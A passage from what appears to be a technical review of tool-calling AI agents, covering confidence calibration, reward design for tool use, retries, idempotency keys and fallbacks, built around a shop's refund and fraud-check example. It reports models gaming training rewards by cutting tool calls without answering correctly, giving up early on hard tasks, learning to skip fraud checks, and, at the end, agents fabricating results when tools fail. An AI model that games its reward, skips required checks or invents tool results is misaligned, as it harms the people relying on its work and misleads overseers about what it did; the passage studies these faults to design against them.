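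On ALFWorld, part of the explanation is that successful runs tend to finish early. Most runs still going at step 45 fail, but the agent's forecasts don't drop enough to reflect this. A simple model given only the step number predicted success better than the agents did. Its AUROC was 0.755 on the Qwen runs, compared with 0.533 for Qwen's forecasts. On the Llama runs, it was 0.768, compared with 0.293 for Llama's forecasts, so Llama tended to forecast higher chances of success for runs that failed than for runs that succeeded. On HotpotQA, the step number had no such advantage. Before building a gate on an agent's forecasts, a developer should test whether a step counter would do better.

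Confidence in individual steps gave little warning of the first mistake. On ALFWorld, Qwen made its first mistake about a third of the way through a run and Llama about a fifth of the way through, and both models' stated confidence in that action averaged above 0.84. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later returned to where it had been before the mistake, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's succeeded, because the detour had used up too many steps.

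At late steps, the agents were too confident about the whole task and not confident enough about the next action, so a correction fitted to one kind of confidence would make the other worse.

### Correcting scores with past results

Isotonic regression is a common way to correct confidence scores. It uses past cases with known outcomes to fit a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy, and the curve can never fall as confidence rises. Suppose the agent gave equal numbers of past answers at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, and 60%, 56% and 75% of them were right. Accuracy drops between the first two levels, so the method replaces both figures with their average, 58%. The software then converts a stated 0.95 to 0.75 before comparing it with the threshold of 0.90, and the agent runs the search it previously skipped.

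In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding and colleagues used this method to reduce the ECE of a model's stated confidence from 0.618 to 0.029 on questions about obscure facts. But the corrected estimates increased reward only slightly, as described earlier. Part of the reason may be that isotonic regression can raise, lower or merge scores but can't put them in a better order. If a gate has a single fixed threshold, correcting the scores is equivalent to moving the threshold on the original scores. The correction is more useful when the threshold varies from case to case, as it does for refunds of different sizes.

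Forecasts can have a low calibration error and still be useless for deciding when to intervene. For example, Lin and colleagues found that isotonic regression reduced Llama's TC-ECE on ALFWorld from 0.650 to below 0.001. But Llama's forecasts ranked runs in the wrong order, and isotonic regression can't reverse an order, so it gave nearly every forecast the same value. On Qwen2.5-32B's HotpotQA runs, the correction cut TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Fitting a separate correction for late steps could address this if the developer has enough long runs.

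The amount of data needed for calibration depends on the threshold. On HotpotQA, 25 past runs improved calibration in about three quarters of trials, and 200 improved it in almost all. The shop would need far more for its fraud gate. If 98.9% of a group of claims are honest, a sample of 200 contains about two fraudulent ones. One more or one fewer would move the estimate by half a percentage point, which is enough to change the decision.

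An older method used a language model to correct stated confidence. In *SMARTCAL*, Shen, Zhu and Chen (2024) found that more than 90% of the confidence scores that models gave their choice of tool were too high. They used trial questions to tabulate stated confidence against actual accuracy. In the paper's example, answers at around 85% confidence were right 70% of the time. A second model then adjusted the scores using the table, though ordinary code could do this more predictably. Together with advice on which tools to use, the correction reduced average ECE from 0.264 to 0.207. On one set of questions, ECE fell from 0.236 to 0.096 for GPT-4 but only from 0.513 to 0.507 for GPT-3.5.

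Conformal methods take a different approach and return a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose the support agent has to work out which order a customer means, and the shop wants the set to include the right order at least 90% of the time:

1. The software takes 99 past cases and calculates 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the right order in each.
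2. It sorts these values from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as a cutoff.
3. For a new customer, it keeps every order whose value is no higher than the cutoff.

If one order remains, the agent can proceed. If several remain, it can search again or ask the customer. The method works even with badly calibrated probabilities, although poor estimates produce larger sets.

The guarantee is easy to misapply to a gate because it covers all the sets together. Suppose that 70 of 100 sets contain one order and 30 contain several, and that all the larger sets include the right one. If 60 of the 70 single orders are right, the overall rate is 90%, but the rate for single orders is only about 86%. An agent that acts only on single orders would therefore be wrong about 14% of the time, rather than 10%.

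The guarantee also requires past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning their order makes no statistical difference. Lin and colleagues point out that steps within a run break this condition because each depends on the ones before it. They list conformal guarantees for whole runs as an open problem.

### When a correction goes out of date

A change of model or prompt can alter how often an agent is right when it states a confidence of 0.95. In the HotpotQA test, the early forecasts were too low for Qwen2.5-32B and too high for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although both had the same questions and instructions. A correction fitted to Qwen would have raised Gemini's early forecasts and made them worse. The developer should therefore refit the correction whenever the model or prompt changes. Hostile input can also shift a model's confidence.

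The threshold can move when a tool's accuracy or price changes. If the shop's records become outdated and answers after a search are right 85% of the time instead of 95%, the threshold for the returns question falls from 0.90 to 0.80. If the price of a search doubles to $0.10 while accuracy stays at 95%, the threshold falls to 0.85. In both cases, a gate left at 0.90 would trigger needless searches.

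Customers can change too. Suppose each claim in a group has a 99.4% chance of being honest, so the shop pays them unchecked. If the odds of fraud double, that chance falls to about 98.8%, just below the threshold for a $120 refund. Neither the agent nor its tools have changed, and the agent may keep reporting the same confidence.

A running gate also limits what the shop can learn about these changes. The shop may never find out whether an answer given without a search was right, and if the agent searches first, the shop doesn't see what the agent would have answered without searching. Lin and colleagues recommend turning off such controls during evaluation or correcting for the cases they hide.

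In a live service, the shop could run the search on a random tenth of the requests where the gate would skip it, and compare the agent's first answer with the record. For every 1,000 skipped searches, this would cost $5 and provide 100 test cases, easily enough to show that answers given with 0.95 confidence are right only 75% of the time. Sampling skipped fraud checks at the same rate would cost $100 per 1,000 and find perhaps one fraud, so the shop would have to combine many months of results or use other evidence, such as claims it later found to be false.

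## Training agents to decide when to call a tool

In every gate described so far, software outside the model makes the final decision. A developer can instead train the model so that its first response, whether a tool call or a direct answer, is usually the right one. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples of good decisions, while reinforcement learning trains it on scores for its own attempts. The examples or scores then have to reflect the trade-offs that would have set a gate's threshold.

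### Learning from labelled examples

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) began *SMART* by measuring needless calls. Their tool overuse rate is the share of all questions on which a model uses a tool even though it can answer correctly without one. If the support agent can answer 80 of 100 questions alone and searches on 40 of those 80, its rate is 40%. On grade-school math problems, the models they tested made unnecessary calls more than 30% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B's rate was above 50%.

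The researchers then built a set of over 3,000 questions that mix easy steps with hard ones. GPT-4o split each question into steps and labelled each step as needing a tool or not, guided by information from the source datasets. It also ran the tools and wrote a short reason for each choice. People checked 5% of its work and approved more than 95% of that sample.

Here is how one model changed after training on these examples. "Before" means the original model, free to use tools as it liked.

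| Llama-3.1-8B on | Calls per question, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.93, 0.88 | 51.0%, 54.8% |
| Facts that change over time | 2.05, 1.05 | 56.0%, 67.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics (new dataset) | 2.53, 0.76 | 83.2%, 83.4% |
| New and obscure facts (new dataset) | 4.03, 1.06 | 16.5%, 29.9% |

Training also increased calls where a model had made too few. On vague requests, where the main tool was asking the user a question, Llama-3.1-70B went from 2.7 questions per request to 3.5, and the share of important missing details it recovered rose from 46% to 69%. For a support agent with two customers of the same name, asking such questions matters more than keeping the number of calls low.

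The weakness of the labels is that they reflect what is hard for language models in general, so small and large models learn the same rule for when to call a tool. This may be why the score of Mistral-Small, which was already good at mathematics, fell from 76.0% to 69.8% when training halved its tool calls.

In *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) based the labels on how well the model could answer without a tool. They had the model answer each training question several times and scored the answers in one of two ways. The consistency score measures how well the answers agree, and the absolute score is the share that match a known correct answer. A model that gives the same wrong date every time to a question has a high consistency score and an absolute score of zero.

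Two kinds of training used these scores. In the implicit kind, questions that score above a cutoff become examples of answering directly, and those below it become examples of calling the tool. In the explicit kind, the model learns to write a confidence score next to its answer, and an ordinary confidence gate uses that score.

To compare policies, they subtracted a price from accuracy:

utility = accuracy − α × share of questions with a tool call

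They set α at 0.2 for a calculator, 0.4 for a search and 0.6 for consulting a stronger model. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions with a search tool, with utility in percentage points:

| Policy | Accuracy | Questions searched | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 62.5% | 0% | 62.5 |
| Always search | 95.8% | 100% | 55.8 |
| Untrained model decides | 89.5% | 78.0% | 58.3 |
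| Outside gate, based on agreement | 87.3% | 45.7% | 69.0 |
| Implicit training, consistency labels | 77.0% | 25.1% | 67.0 |
| Implicit training, absolute labels | 91.1% | 42.3% | 74.2 |

Training on consistency labels did slightly worse than an outside gate that uses much the same signal, so training's advantage seems to come from the known answers. With Qwen2.5-7B on the same task, implicit training scored about the same as the gate even with absolute labels (67.1 and 67.0). Training still has a practical benefit, because the trained model responds once, while the gate needs several sample answers for every question.

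### When a price on calls teaches the wrong lesson

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a label for each decision. The developer scores the outcome and charges for the calls:

reward = correctness − λ × number of calls

The reward is 1 for a correct outcome and 0 for an incorrect one, minus λ for each tool call. If a call raises the probability of a correct outcome by less than λ, skipping it gives a higher average reward.

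Suppose the record search raises the support agent's accuracy on some type of question from 65% to 95%. Suppose also that one disputed claim in 100 is false and, for the moment, that the fraud check never errs, so it raises the share of correct refund decisions from 99% to 100%. These are the average rewards:

| λ | Answer alone | Search first | Pay unchecked | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
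| 0.005 | 0.650 | 0.945 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| 0.05 | 0.650 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.950 |
| 0.40 | 0.650 | 0.550 | 0.990 | 0.600 |

With λ at 0.05, the agent learns to search but to skip the fraud check. If the refunds are $1,000 each, skipping the check loses the shop $10 for every dollar it saves. But the reward penalizes a $1,000 loss no more than a wrong delivery date, because each counts as one wrong answer.

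A realistic check makes this worse. At the accuracy used earlier, it catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If the reward counts each false alarm as a mistake, checking lowers the share of correct decisions from 99.0% to 97.9%, and the agent would learn to skip the check even if the reward included no penalty for using it.

The obvious fix is to set the reward in dollars, with a penalty of $1 for a check, $10 for a false alarm and $1,000 for paying a false claim. Checking is then the best choice, as it was in the earlier calculation for $1,000 refunds.

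Even this can fail under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method in which the model makes several attempts at the same task. The software subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose half the attempts at each claim run the check and half don't, and the check gives the right result. On an honest claim, the scores are −1 for checking and 0 for skipping, which become −1 and +1. On a false claim, they are −1 for checking and −1,000 for skipping, which become +1 and −1. Because the division removes the size of the loss, each false claim pushes the model toward checking only as hard as each of the 99 honest ones pushes it toward skipping. A developer can preserve the differences in dollar amounts by dividing all the scores in the batch by the same number instead of using a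 separate one for each claim.

*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) describes a closely related fault. When every attempt in a group is correct, only the number of tool calls separates them, so a correct attempt with more calls than average gets a negative score. Tiny differences in the number of calls can then have large effects on training.

Another flaw of the simple reward is that a model can improve its score by giving up early on hard tasks it usually fails, since a wrong answer scores −3λ after three calls and 0 after none.

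### Rewards that charge only for success

In *OTC*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) added a bonus for making fewer tool calls to the score for correctness, and the model raised its total score by making fewer calls without answering correctly. Their method, optimal tool call-controlled policy optimization (OTC), multiplies the two scores instead, so a wrong answer scores zero however few calls the model makes.

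In its GRPO version, OTC compares the number of calls in an attempt, m, with the smallest number in any correct attempt at the same question so far, n. When n is at least 1, the formula for the efficiency score simplifies to:

efficiency = sin(π × m / (m + n))

If one call has been enough before (n = 1), an attempt scores 1 with one call, 0.87 with two and 0.71 with three. When n is 0, the score starts at 1 for no calls and falls along a similar curve.

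The researchers compared OTC with Search-R1, which trains a search agent without penalizing calls. With Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, the GRPO version of OTC cut searches from 3.28 per question to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.4%. On HotpotQA, it cut searches by 73%, and accuracy fell from 38.0% to 36.6%. The method did less well with code. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, calls fell from 2.0 to 0.6 and accuracy from 26.7% to 20.0%, though the researchers call these code results preliminary.

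Multiplying doesn't stop training from discouraging a check that rarely changes the decision. Most claims are honest, so the agent will soon pay one correctly without running a fraud check. That sets n to 0, and from then on the agent loses reward whenever it runs the check on that claim.

AdaTIR penalizes tool calls only on correct attempts at easier tasks, which it identifies by how often the model solves them. With AdaTIR, Qwen2.5-7B almost stopped using tools on grade-school mathematics (from 0.83 calls to 0.02), and its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On AIME 2024, it kept most of its calls (from 2.02 to 1.45) and improved from 33.8% to 37.1%. The solve rate is a sensible way to judge the difficulty of mathematics problems, but a poor way to judge refund claims. In a shop where an agent that pays every claim is right 99% of the time, the claims look easy, so the full penalty applies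 to tool calls.

Alibaba's Metis, an agent that answers questions about images, separates the two goals further. It can run code, for example to enlarge part of a picture, and search by text or image. Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, argue that a single combined reward can't be tuned well: a large charge suppresses calls the model needs, and a small one disappears among the much larger differences in accuracy. Their method works in four steps:

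1. The model makes 16 attempts at a question.
2. The software scores all 16 for accuracy and compares them with one another.
3. It scores only the correct attempts for efficiency, as 1 / (calls + 1), and compares them only with other correct ones. If fewer than two are correct, it skips this step.
4. It adds the two training signals, giving accuracy a weight of 1 and efficiency a smaller weight.

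Early in training, few attempts are right and accuracy dominates. The pressure to save calls grows as the model improves.

| Efficiency weight | Fine detail in images (V* Bench) | Reasoning about charts (CharXiv) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 86.4% | 46.3% |
| 0 (accuracy only) | 88.7% | 51.0% |
| 0.10 | 88.0% | 52.7% |
| 0.15 | 91.1% | 54.1% |
| 0.20 | 87.4% | 51.5% |

Yan and colleagues report that tool use fell from 98% with accuracy-only training to 2% with Metis. In their introduction they describe the calls as "redundant", but the figures cover all tool use, whether or not it was needed. The rise in accuracy shows only that most of the missing calls were unnecessary on these tests. The agent is also instructed to verify when it is uncertain about a critical detail, "not as a routine step". A fraud check is routine because it is meant to catch cases where the agent sees no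 reason for doubt.

### What happens to necessary calls

Few of these studies examine which calls the training removed. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge the removed calls. For a 9-billion-parameter model trained with the paper's own method, 58% of the removed calls repeated earlier ones and 20% had added no useful information, but 21% were necessary. The model's calls fell by 59% on GAIA, a set of long research tasks, while its success rate hardly changed (from 40.2% to 39.8%), so the success rate alone did not show that necessary calls had been removed.

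Their study also shows that penalizing tool calls can nearly eliminate them. When they trained a 27-billion-parameter model with OTC, its calls dropped to 0.01 per attempt after about 300 training steps, though smaller models didn't collapse this way. Ye and colleagues attribute such collapses partly to rewarding agents for making fewer calls even when they have gathered no evidence. Training can also get stuck in this state, because once every attempt in a group makes the same number of calls, the penalty no longer distinguishes between them.

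CARE-PO gives each task a fixed budget of calls, estimated before training from a successful example, and a checklist of evidence that the agent should gather. The cost of an attempt is:

cost = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + share of evidence missing

An attempt that makes no calls and finds no evidence counts as using the full budget, even if its answer is right. A lucky guess therefore counts as using as much as an attempt that used its whole budget and found all the evidence. The 27-billion-parameter model made 5.2 calls per task, down from 10.7, and its success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4%.

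Rewarding agents for following a checklist is the best reply to the objection that trained policies ignore rare losses. A shop could put a fraud check on the checklist for every disputed delivery, and the reward would then penalize skipping it even when the claim is true. The shop could also train on simulated claims in which fraud is more common than in real ones, as long as the rewards reflected the true rate. But a developer who can write the fraud check into a reward can also make it an eligibility rule, which would block every unchecked refund on a disputed delivery, whereas training only makes such refunds less likely.

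### TRUST

The rewards above are based on whole attempts, so they can penalize a correct tool call because a later mistake spoiled the answer, as Ma, Yang and colleagues point out. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead scores individual decisions. At each one, the agent can answer, call a tool, ask the user for information, or say that it can't help.

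They started from the finding that ordinary reinforcement learning made the model confident in its mistakes as well as its right decisions. They measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is 1 when a model is certain of every token it writes and rises as the tokens become less probable. Before training, wrong decisions tended to have higher perplexity than right ones, and the two distributions overlapped by 34.5%. After ordinary training on right and wrong decisions, the overlap was 70.2%. A team that trained its agent this way and kept an existing gate based on token probabilities could find that the gate no longer caught many mistakes.

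Their method, TRUST, adds uncertainty to the reward:

reward = format score + answer score + c × decision score

The multiplier c lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 when right and wrong decisions have the same average perplexity, and about 0.73 when the average for wrong decisions is 0.1 higher. With TRUST, the overlap was 35.3%.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on When2Call, a benchmark for this four-way choice. They compared TRUST with ordinary reinforcement learning and with SAGE, which leaves the model unchanged and uses uncertainty estimates to decide when to ask a clarifying question.

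| Method | Accuracy | Answered directly when it shouldn't | Unsupported tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.4% | 17.1% | 41.5% |
| SAGE | 73.4% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 24.8% | 5.7% |
| TRUST | 80.8% | 5.1% | 17.8% |

With ordinary training, the model learned to avoid tools and answer without them. TRUST reversed this tendency but also led to more unsupported calls. That tradeoff is good for a record search, where a needless call costs five cents, but dangerous for a refund tool.

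Removing c cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.5%, though the reason isn't entirely clear. All attempts at a request share the same c, so it can't favor one attempt over another for being suitably uncertain. It changes how much the decision counts relative to the format and the answer. The decision score is lenient, giving 3 points for the right decision and 2 for answering directly when a tool was needed.

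### Trained policies compared with outside gates

A trained policy usually takes less compute to run. TRUST and implicit training add no extra samples or model calls, while SAGE and agreement gates do. A trained model can also respond to details that a single score leaves out, such as a customer mentioning mid-conversation that the order was a gift.

A trained policy is harder to inspect and adjust than a gate. A developer can read a gate's threshold, test it on old cases and change it in a minute. If the fraud check's price falls to $0.50, the shop can recalculate the threshold, but a model trained with implicit labels needs another round of training. Some methods leave room for adjustment. Explicit training has a threshold, and Calibrate-Then-Act puts probabilities and costs in the prompt. CARE-PO trains the model with a "low" or "high" effort tag in the prompt and penalizes each call more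 heavily under "low". On GAIA, the 9-billion-parameter model made 3.4 calls with the low tag and 4.4 with the high one. The tags had much less effect on the untrained model, which still made 7.0 calls with the low tag, so the effect depends on training as well as the prompt. But the shop gets only two settings, and both apply to all tools, so it can't discourage fraud checks without also discouraging searches.

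These habits don't always carry over to new tasks. With OTC, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on one set of trivia questions outside its training data while cutting searches from 3.35 to 0.43. On Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. CARE-PO's 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on all four question sets outside its training data, with either tag, but the 27-billion-parameter version showed no significant loss. *ToolSciVer* (2026) reused OTC's efficiency score to train a model that checks scientific claims with visual tools. Calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and accuracy rose by four to five points. This shows that the reward can work for new tools when a model is trained to use them, but not that an existing policy can adapt to them.

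TRUST provides a more direct test because the researchers trained on When2Call and tested on other benchmarks. On ToolSandbox, the score rose from 52.9 to 56.4, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 39.4. On BFCL-V4, a broad test of function calling, TRUST raised the overall score from 38.6 to 48.0. Much of that gain came from one category, where the score rose from an unusually low 38.0 to 89.2. In conversations with several turns, the closest match to customer support, the score fell from 52.0 to 49.6. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) argue in *ToolRL* that supervised fine-tuning in particular struggles with unfamiliar tools, though the SMART models did well on new questions with familiar ones.

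None of these tests includes a rare, expensive mistake like a false $1,000 claim, so good results on them are little reason for the shop to drop its eligibility rule. A policy's training may also have included few broken tools. When preparing Metis's supervised examples, Yan and colleagues discarded every run in which the code failed to execute. This kept the model from learning to ignore errors and invent results, but it also removed any examples of recovering from a failed call.

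## Retries and fallback sequences after a failed call

A model that saw few broken tools in training may respond badly when one fails, so developers often write the response in advance as a fallback sequence. Suppose the support agent requests a fraud check on the $120 coffee grinder and the service doesn't answer. A full sequence has seven steps:

1. Detect that the call failed.
2. Judge whether the failure will pass or last.
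3. Retry a passing failure, waiting longer each time.
4. Stop calling a service that keeps failing.
5. Try another tool or model.
6. Return whatever doesn't depend on the missing result.
7. Stop.

### Will the failure pass?

A signalled failure is easy to detect, because the response contains an error code or never arrives. What to do next depends on the kind of failure. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, distinguish four:

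| Failure | Example | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | A dropped connection or a rate limit | Repeat the same call, if that is safe |
| Fixable | A required argument is empty | Correct the argument and call again |
| Lasting | The service refuses permission | Stop calling and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing | Depends on the context |

In the documentation for LangChain, an open-source framework for building agents, how an error is handled depends on its type. Software retries calls that fail because of timeouts or rate limits, the model receives errors it can correct, and the run pauses for errors that need human input.

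Models often don't retry a call after a temporary error, which is a good reason not to leave these failures to them. Woo and colleagues gave six open models a tool result containing a temporary error, and five of the six repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. They then built software that recognizes common errors and gives the model a note on what failed and what to do. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, this raised success on tasks with explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models of 7–8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for larger ones. On a second benchmark it made no measurable difference.

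The software had to infer the type of failure from the wording of the error. On ToolMaze, it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of explicit errors, the wrong advice for 3.9%, and no advice for the rest. A version given the true type of every failure scored 17 to 19 points higher, so tools that label their failures as temporary or permanent could help a great deal.

Deleting the failed call from the conversation can make a model less likely to stop after a lasting error. Llama-3.3-70B stopped 95% of the time when the software left the conversation unchanged, but only 2% of the time when the software removed the failed call and added a note to the user's earlier message. When the software kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message, the model stopped 100% of the time.

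It is hard to tell from public data how often a retry can help. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, used a language model to classify 57,240 discussion threads from open-source projects that supply tools through the Model Context Protocol. In the fault mix they derived from the reported failures, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% were intermittent, and 0.75% were brief. But people report bugs they can reproduce, and few would report a two-second network fault, so a team setting a retry policy needs counts from its own logs.

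The same study injected faults in those proportions into agents running on two models from one family. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the 120-billion-parameter model lost at least as large a share of its normal score as the 20-billion-parameter one. The agents' reactions also varied by framework. An agent that planned in rounds usually switched to another tool, while those built with LangChain and OpenAI's toolkit gave up on tools more often than they retried.

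### Retries and how they multiply

By default, LangChain's retry component retries a failed call twice, waiting one second before the first retry and two seconds before the second. If it is set to retry more times, the delay keeps doubling, up to 60 seconds. It also varies each delay at random by up to 25%, a technique called jitter, so that agents that failed together don't all retry at once. AWS's *Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* recommends full jitter, which picks a random delay between zero and the current maximum.

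Suppose 5% of fraud checks fail at the first attempt, 4% from passing faults and 1% from lasting ones. If passing faults strike each attempt independently, they will hit all three attempts only 0.006% of the time. Two retries therefore cut the failure rate from 5% to about 1%, and a fourth attempt would barely lower it further. The independence assumption is optimistic, because two retries within about three seconds can't outlast a one-minute outage.

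Retries in different layers multiply. Many service libraries, including those from AWS, retry failed calls themselves. If LangChain makes three attempts, the fraud service's library makes three for each of those, and the model requests the check twice more after the final error, one fraud check becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. A provider that charges $1 per request, including failed ones, would bill $27 for a decision about $120. The extra traffic also slows the recovery of a service that was failing because it was overloaded. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) argues that this damage arises from the whole chain of services, while most protections act at one point in it.

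The simplest protection is to let only one layer retry. A retry budget also helps by limiting the share of traffic that can be retries. AWS recommends one budget for each run of an agent and another shared by all runs, because a hundred agents can each stay within a modest limit and still together overwhelm a service.

### Retrying a refund

LangChain's retry component covers every tool unless the developer lists particular ones, and by default it retries any error the software has not classified. A shop that turned it on without changing these defaults would therefore also retry failed calls to its refund tool. If the first call refunded the customer but the reply was lost, a retry could issue a second refund.

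An idempotency key prevents this. The software sends an identifier with the request, and a payment service that has already processed that identifier returns the original result without paying again. AWS's *Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends computing the key from the contents of the request, because a key that contains the time or a fresh random number changes with every attempt. But if those contents include a reason written by the model, "parcel missing" and "parcel never arrived" produce different keys, and the customer gets $240. A claim number that the software assigned at the start is safer.

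The software should also attach the key itself, because a shop has no reason to let a payment depend on the model choosing the right one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse a valid key after a timeout when the conversation also contains another one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt described the extra one as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was a "Candidate recovery key".

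If a payment service doesn't accept such keys, the software can check whether the refund went through before trying again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that checking first substantially reduced duplicate actions while task success stayed high. The check fails if it reads old information. For example, if the payment list takes five minutes to update, an agent that checks sooner will see no refund and pay again.

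### Cutting off a broken service

If the fraud service is down for an hour, retrying every claim makes each customer wait for nothing. A circuit breaker stops this. It is a piece of software between the agent and the tool, with three states:

- Normal: calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- Blocked: every call fails at once without reaching the service.
- Probing: after a set time, the breaker lets a test call through. Success restores normal service, and failure blocks it again.

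AWS's *Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* gives example settings for a circuit breaker that blocks the tool when more than 50% of calls fail within 60 seconds or after five timeouts in a row, then tests it again after 30 seconds. If each attempt takes 10 seconds to time out, a customer waits about 33 seconds under LangChain's default retries before the agent moves on. The breaker blocks the tool during the second customer's attempts, and later customers go straight to the next step of the sequence.

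These settings suit a busy service. A shop that runs one fraud check a minute would cut off its provider after a single error, so the percentage rule needs a minimum number of calls. The breaker should also ignore errors that the agent caused, such as a malformed order number, or errors from one conversation could block the tool for everyone. The breaker's state has to be in storage that all the agents share, or the agent in each new conversation would have to detect the outage again. AWS also warns of breakers that never close again because nobody built the probe, which leaves the agent without a tool that has recovered.

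### When the retries run out

In LangChain, an exception in a tool halts the run if there is no error handling. If the developer has installed the retry component and its last attempt fails, it gives the model a message describing the error, and the run continues. The developer can instead set the component to raise the error again, which stops the agent.

A shop that adds retries to make its fraud check more dependable therefore also gives the model a new decision about whether to pay when the check is unavailable. The refund rule described earlier would still block the payment, but if the shop relies only on an instruction in the prompt, the model may pay anyway.

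### A backup can fail for the same reason

The next step is to try something else, such as a second fraud-check provider. If each provider fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. But two providers may run in the same data center or depend on the same order database. Suppose a shared cause takes both down 2% of the time, and each still fails 5% of the time overall. In the remaining 98% of the time, each must fail with probability q:

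q = (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.98 ≈ 0.031

both fail = 0.02 + 0.98 × q² ≈ 0.021

Even with the backup, the shop now has no fraud check 2.1% of the time, more than eight times the rate expected if the two providers failed independently. When the first provider is down, the second is also down about 42% of the time. Making the backup itself more dependable would hardly help, because nearly all of the 2.1% comes from the shared cause.

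A fallback can also cause a second, larger failure. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes an outage at Amazon in about 2001. The retail website's servers read delivery speeds from local caches and queried a central database directly if a cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every server then queried the database at once, and it locked up. This took down the whole website and Amazon's fulfillment centers worldwide, which needed the same database. Without the fallback, the site would only have stopped showing delivery speeds.

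According to the article, Amazon almost never uses fallbacks because they run rarely, are hard to test and can hide bugs for years. AWS's newer guidance for agents recommends that critical tools fall back first to another tool, then to a reduced service, and then to a person. The older objection is much weaker if the shop uses its fallback all the time. For example, it could send one fraud check in ten to the backup provider, and would then find out if that provider was broken or inaccurate before having to rely on it.

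### What a substitute does to the answer

Even when a fallback works, its result may not mean the same thing as the original. If the record search is down, the agent could use a copy of the order saved on Monday, which shows the grinder as still in transit, although the carrier delivered it on Tuesday. The shop's rule allows a refund without a fraud check when the record shows the parcel as undelivered, so an agent using Monday's copy could skip the check. The rule has to test the age of the record itself, because a cache that returns Monday's data can still satisfy a requirement for a search "within the past hour".

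AWS's *Implement intelligent caching and failure handling for tool results* recommends setting an expiry time for each kind of data and deleting a saved result as soon as its source changes. It also suggests reusing results for requests with similar meanings, which is risky for order records because "Find Maria Silva's grinder order" may closely resemble a request from another customer with the same name.

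A weaker check changes the odds. Suppose the backup has the same 2% false-alarm rate as the usual fraud check but catches only 50% of false claims instead of 90%, and 95% of the claims are honest:

| Check that returned "clear" | Remaining chance of fraud | Expected loss on a $120 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.5% | $0.64 |
| Backup | 2.6% | $3.14 |

Both rows contain the word "clear", and the refund rule will accept either result if the backup's result carries the usual tool's name. This could easily happen, and AWS's architecture blog recommends fallbacks that keep the same data format so that the rest of the system works unchanged. The format should at least include the name of the tool that produced the result. The shop could then accept a backup "clear" for small refunds and hold the large ones.

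A fallback model uses the confidence threshold that the shop fitted to the main model. Two models can report the same confidence and be right at different rates, so the fallback model needs its own correction, as described earlier. If the shop hasn't fitted one, it can run the record search whenever the fallback model is in use.

AWS's *Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* warns against fallbacks that silently lower quality and says the agent should tell users when this happens. AWS's *Design modular, fault-tolerant agentic reasoning components* recommends logging which model and search method produced each answer. Without that log, a developer who sees accuracy fall can't tell whether the main model got worse or the agent used the fallback more often.

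Switching models also requires the software to detect that the first one failed. According to LangChain's documentation, providers report a refusal as a successful response, so a run can end as if it had succeeded. An optional component turns such refusals into errors so that the software can call the next model. The component doesn't detect refusals written as ordinary text.

### Partial results and stopping

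When no substitute is acceptable, the agent may still be able to give a useful partial answer. If the record search worked but the fraud check failed, it can tell the customer what the carrier recorded and leave the refund undecided. This works because the carrier's record is useful without the fraud result. A total, however, requires every item, so if a search for earlier refunds returns only three of the customer's six, their sum is wrong. The software should also mark the missing fraud result as "unavailable" instead of omitting it, because the agent can't report the gap if nothing in its input shows it.

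The sequence needs a limit, because without one a model that gets an error message can keep trying. LangChain sets no limit on calls unless the developer adds one. By default, an agent that reaches a limit on tool calls can't make more of them but can continue running, while reaching a limit on model calls ends the run. When the agent stops, it should leave the claim open and keep a record of every call and its result, so that a person or a later run can continue without repeating those calls.

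### Bad data that never triggers the sequence

None of these steps runs if the agent doesn't notice the failure. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often this happens with a test environment called RetryRealistic. It gives agents a real file system, real databases, a local web server and a restricted command line, so a locked file produces a real operating-system error. Each of the 30 tasks needs two to seven tool calls and has another route to the answer if a tool fails.

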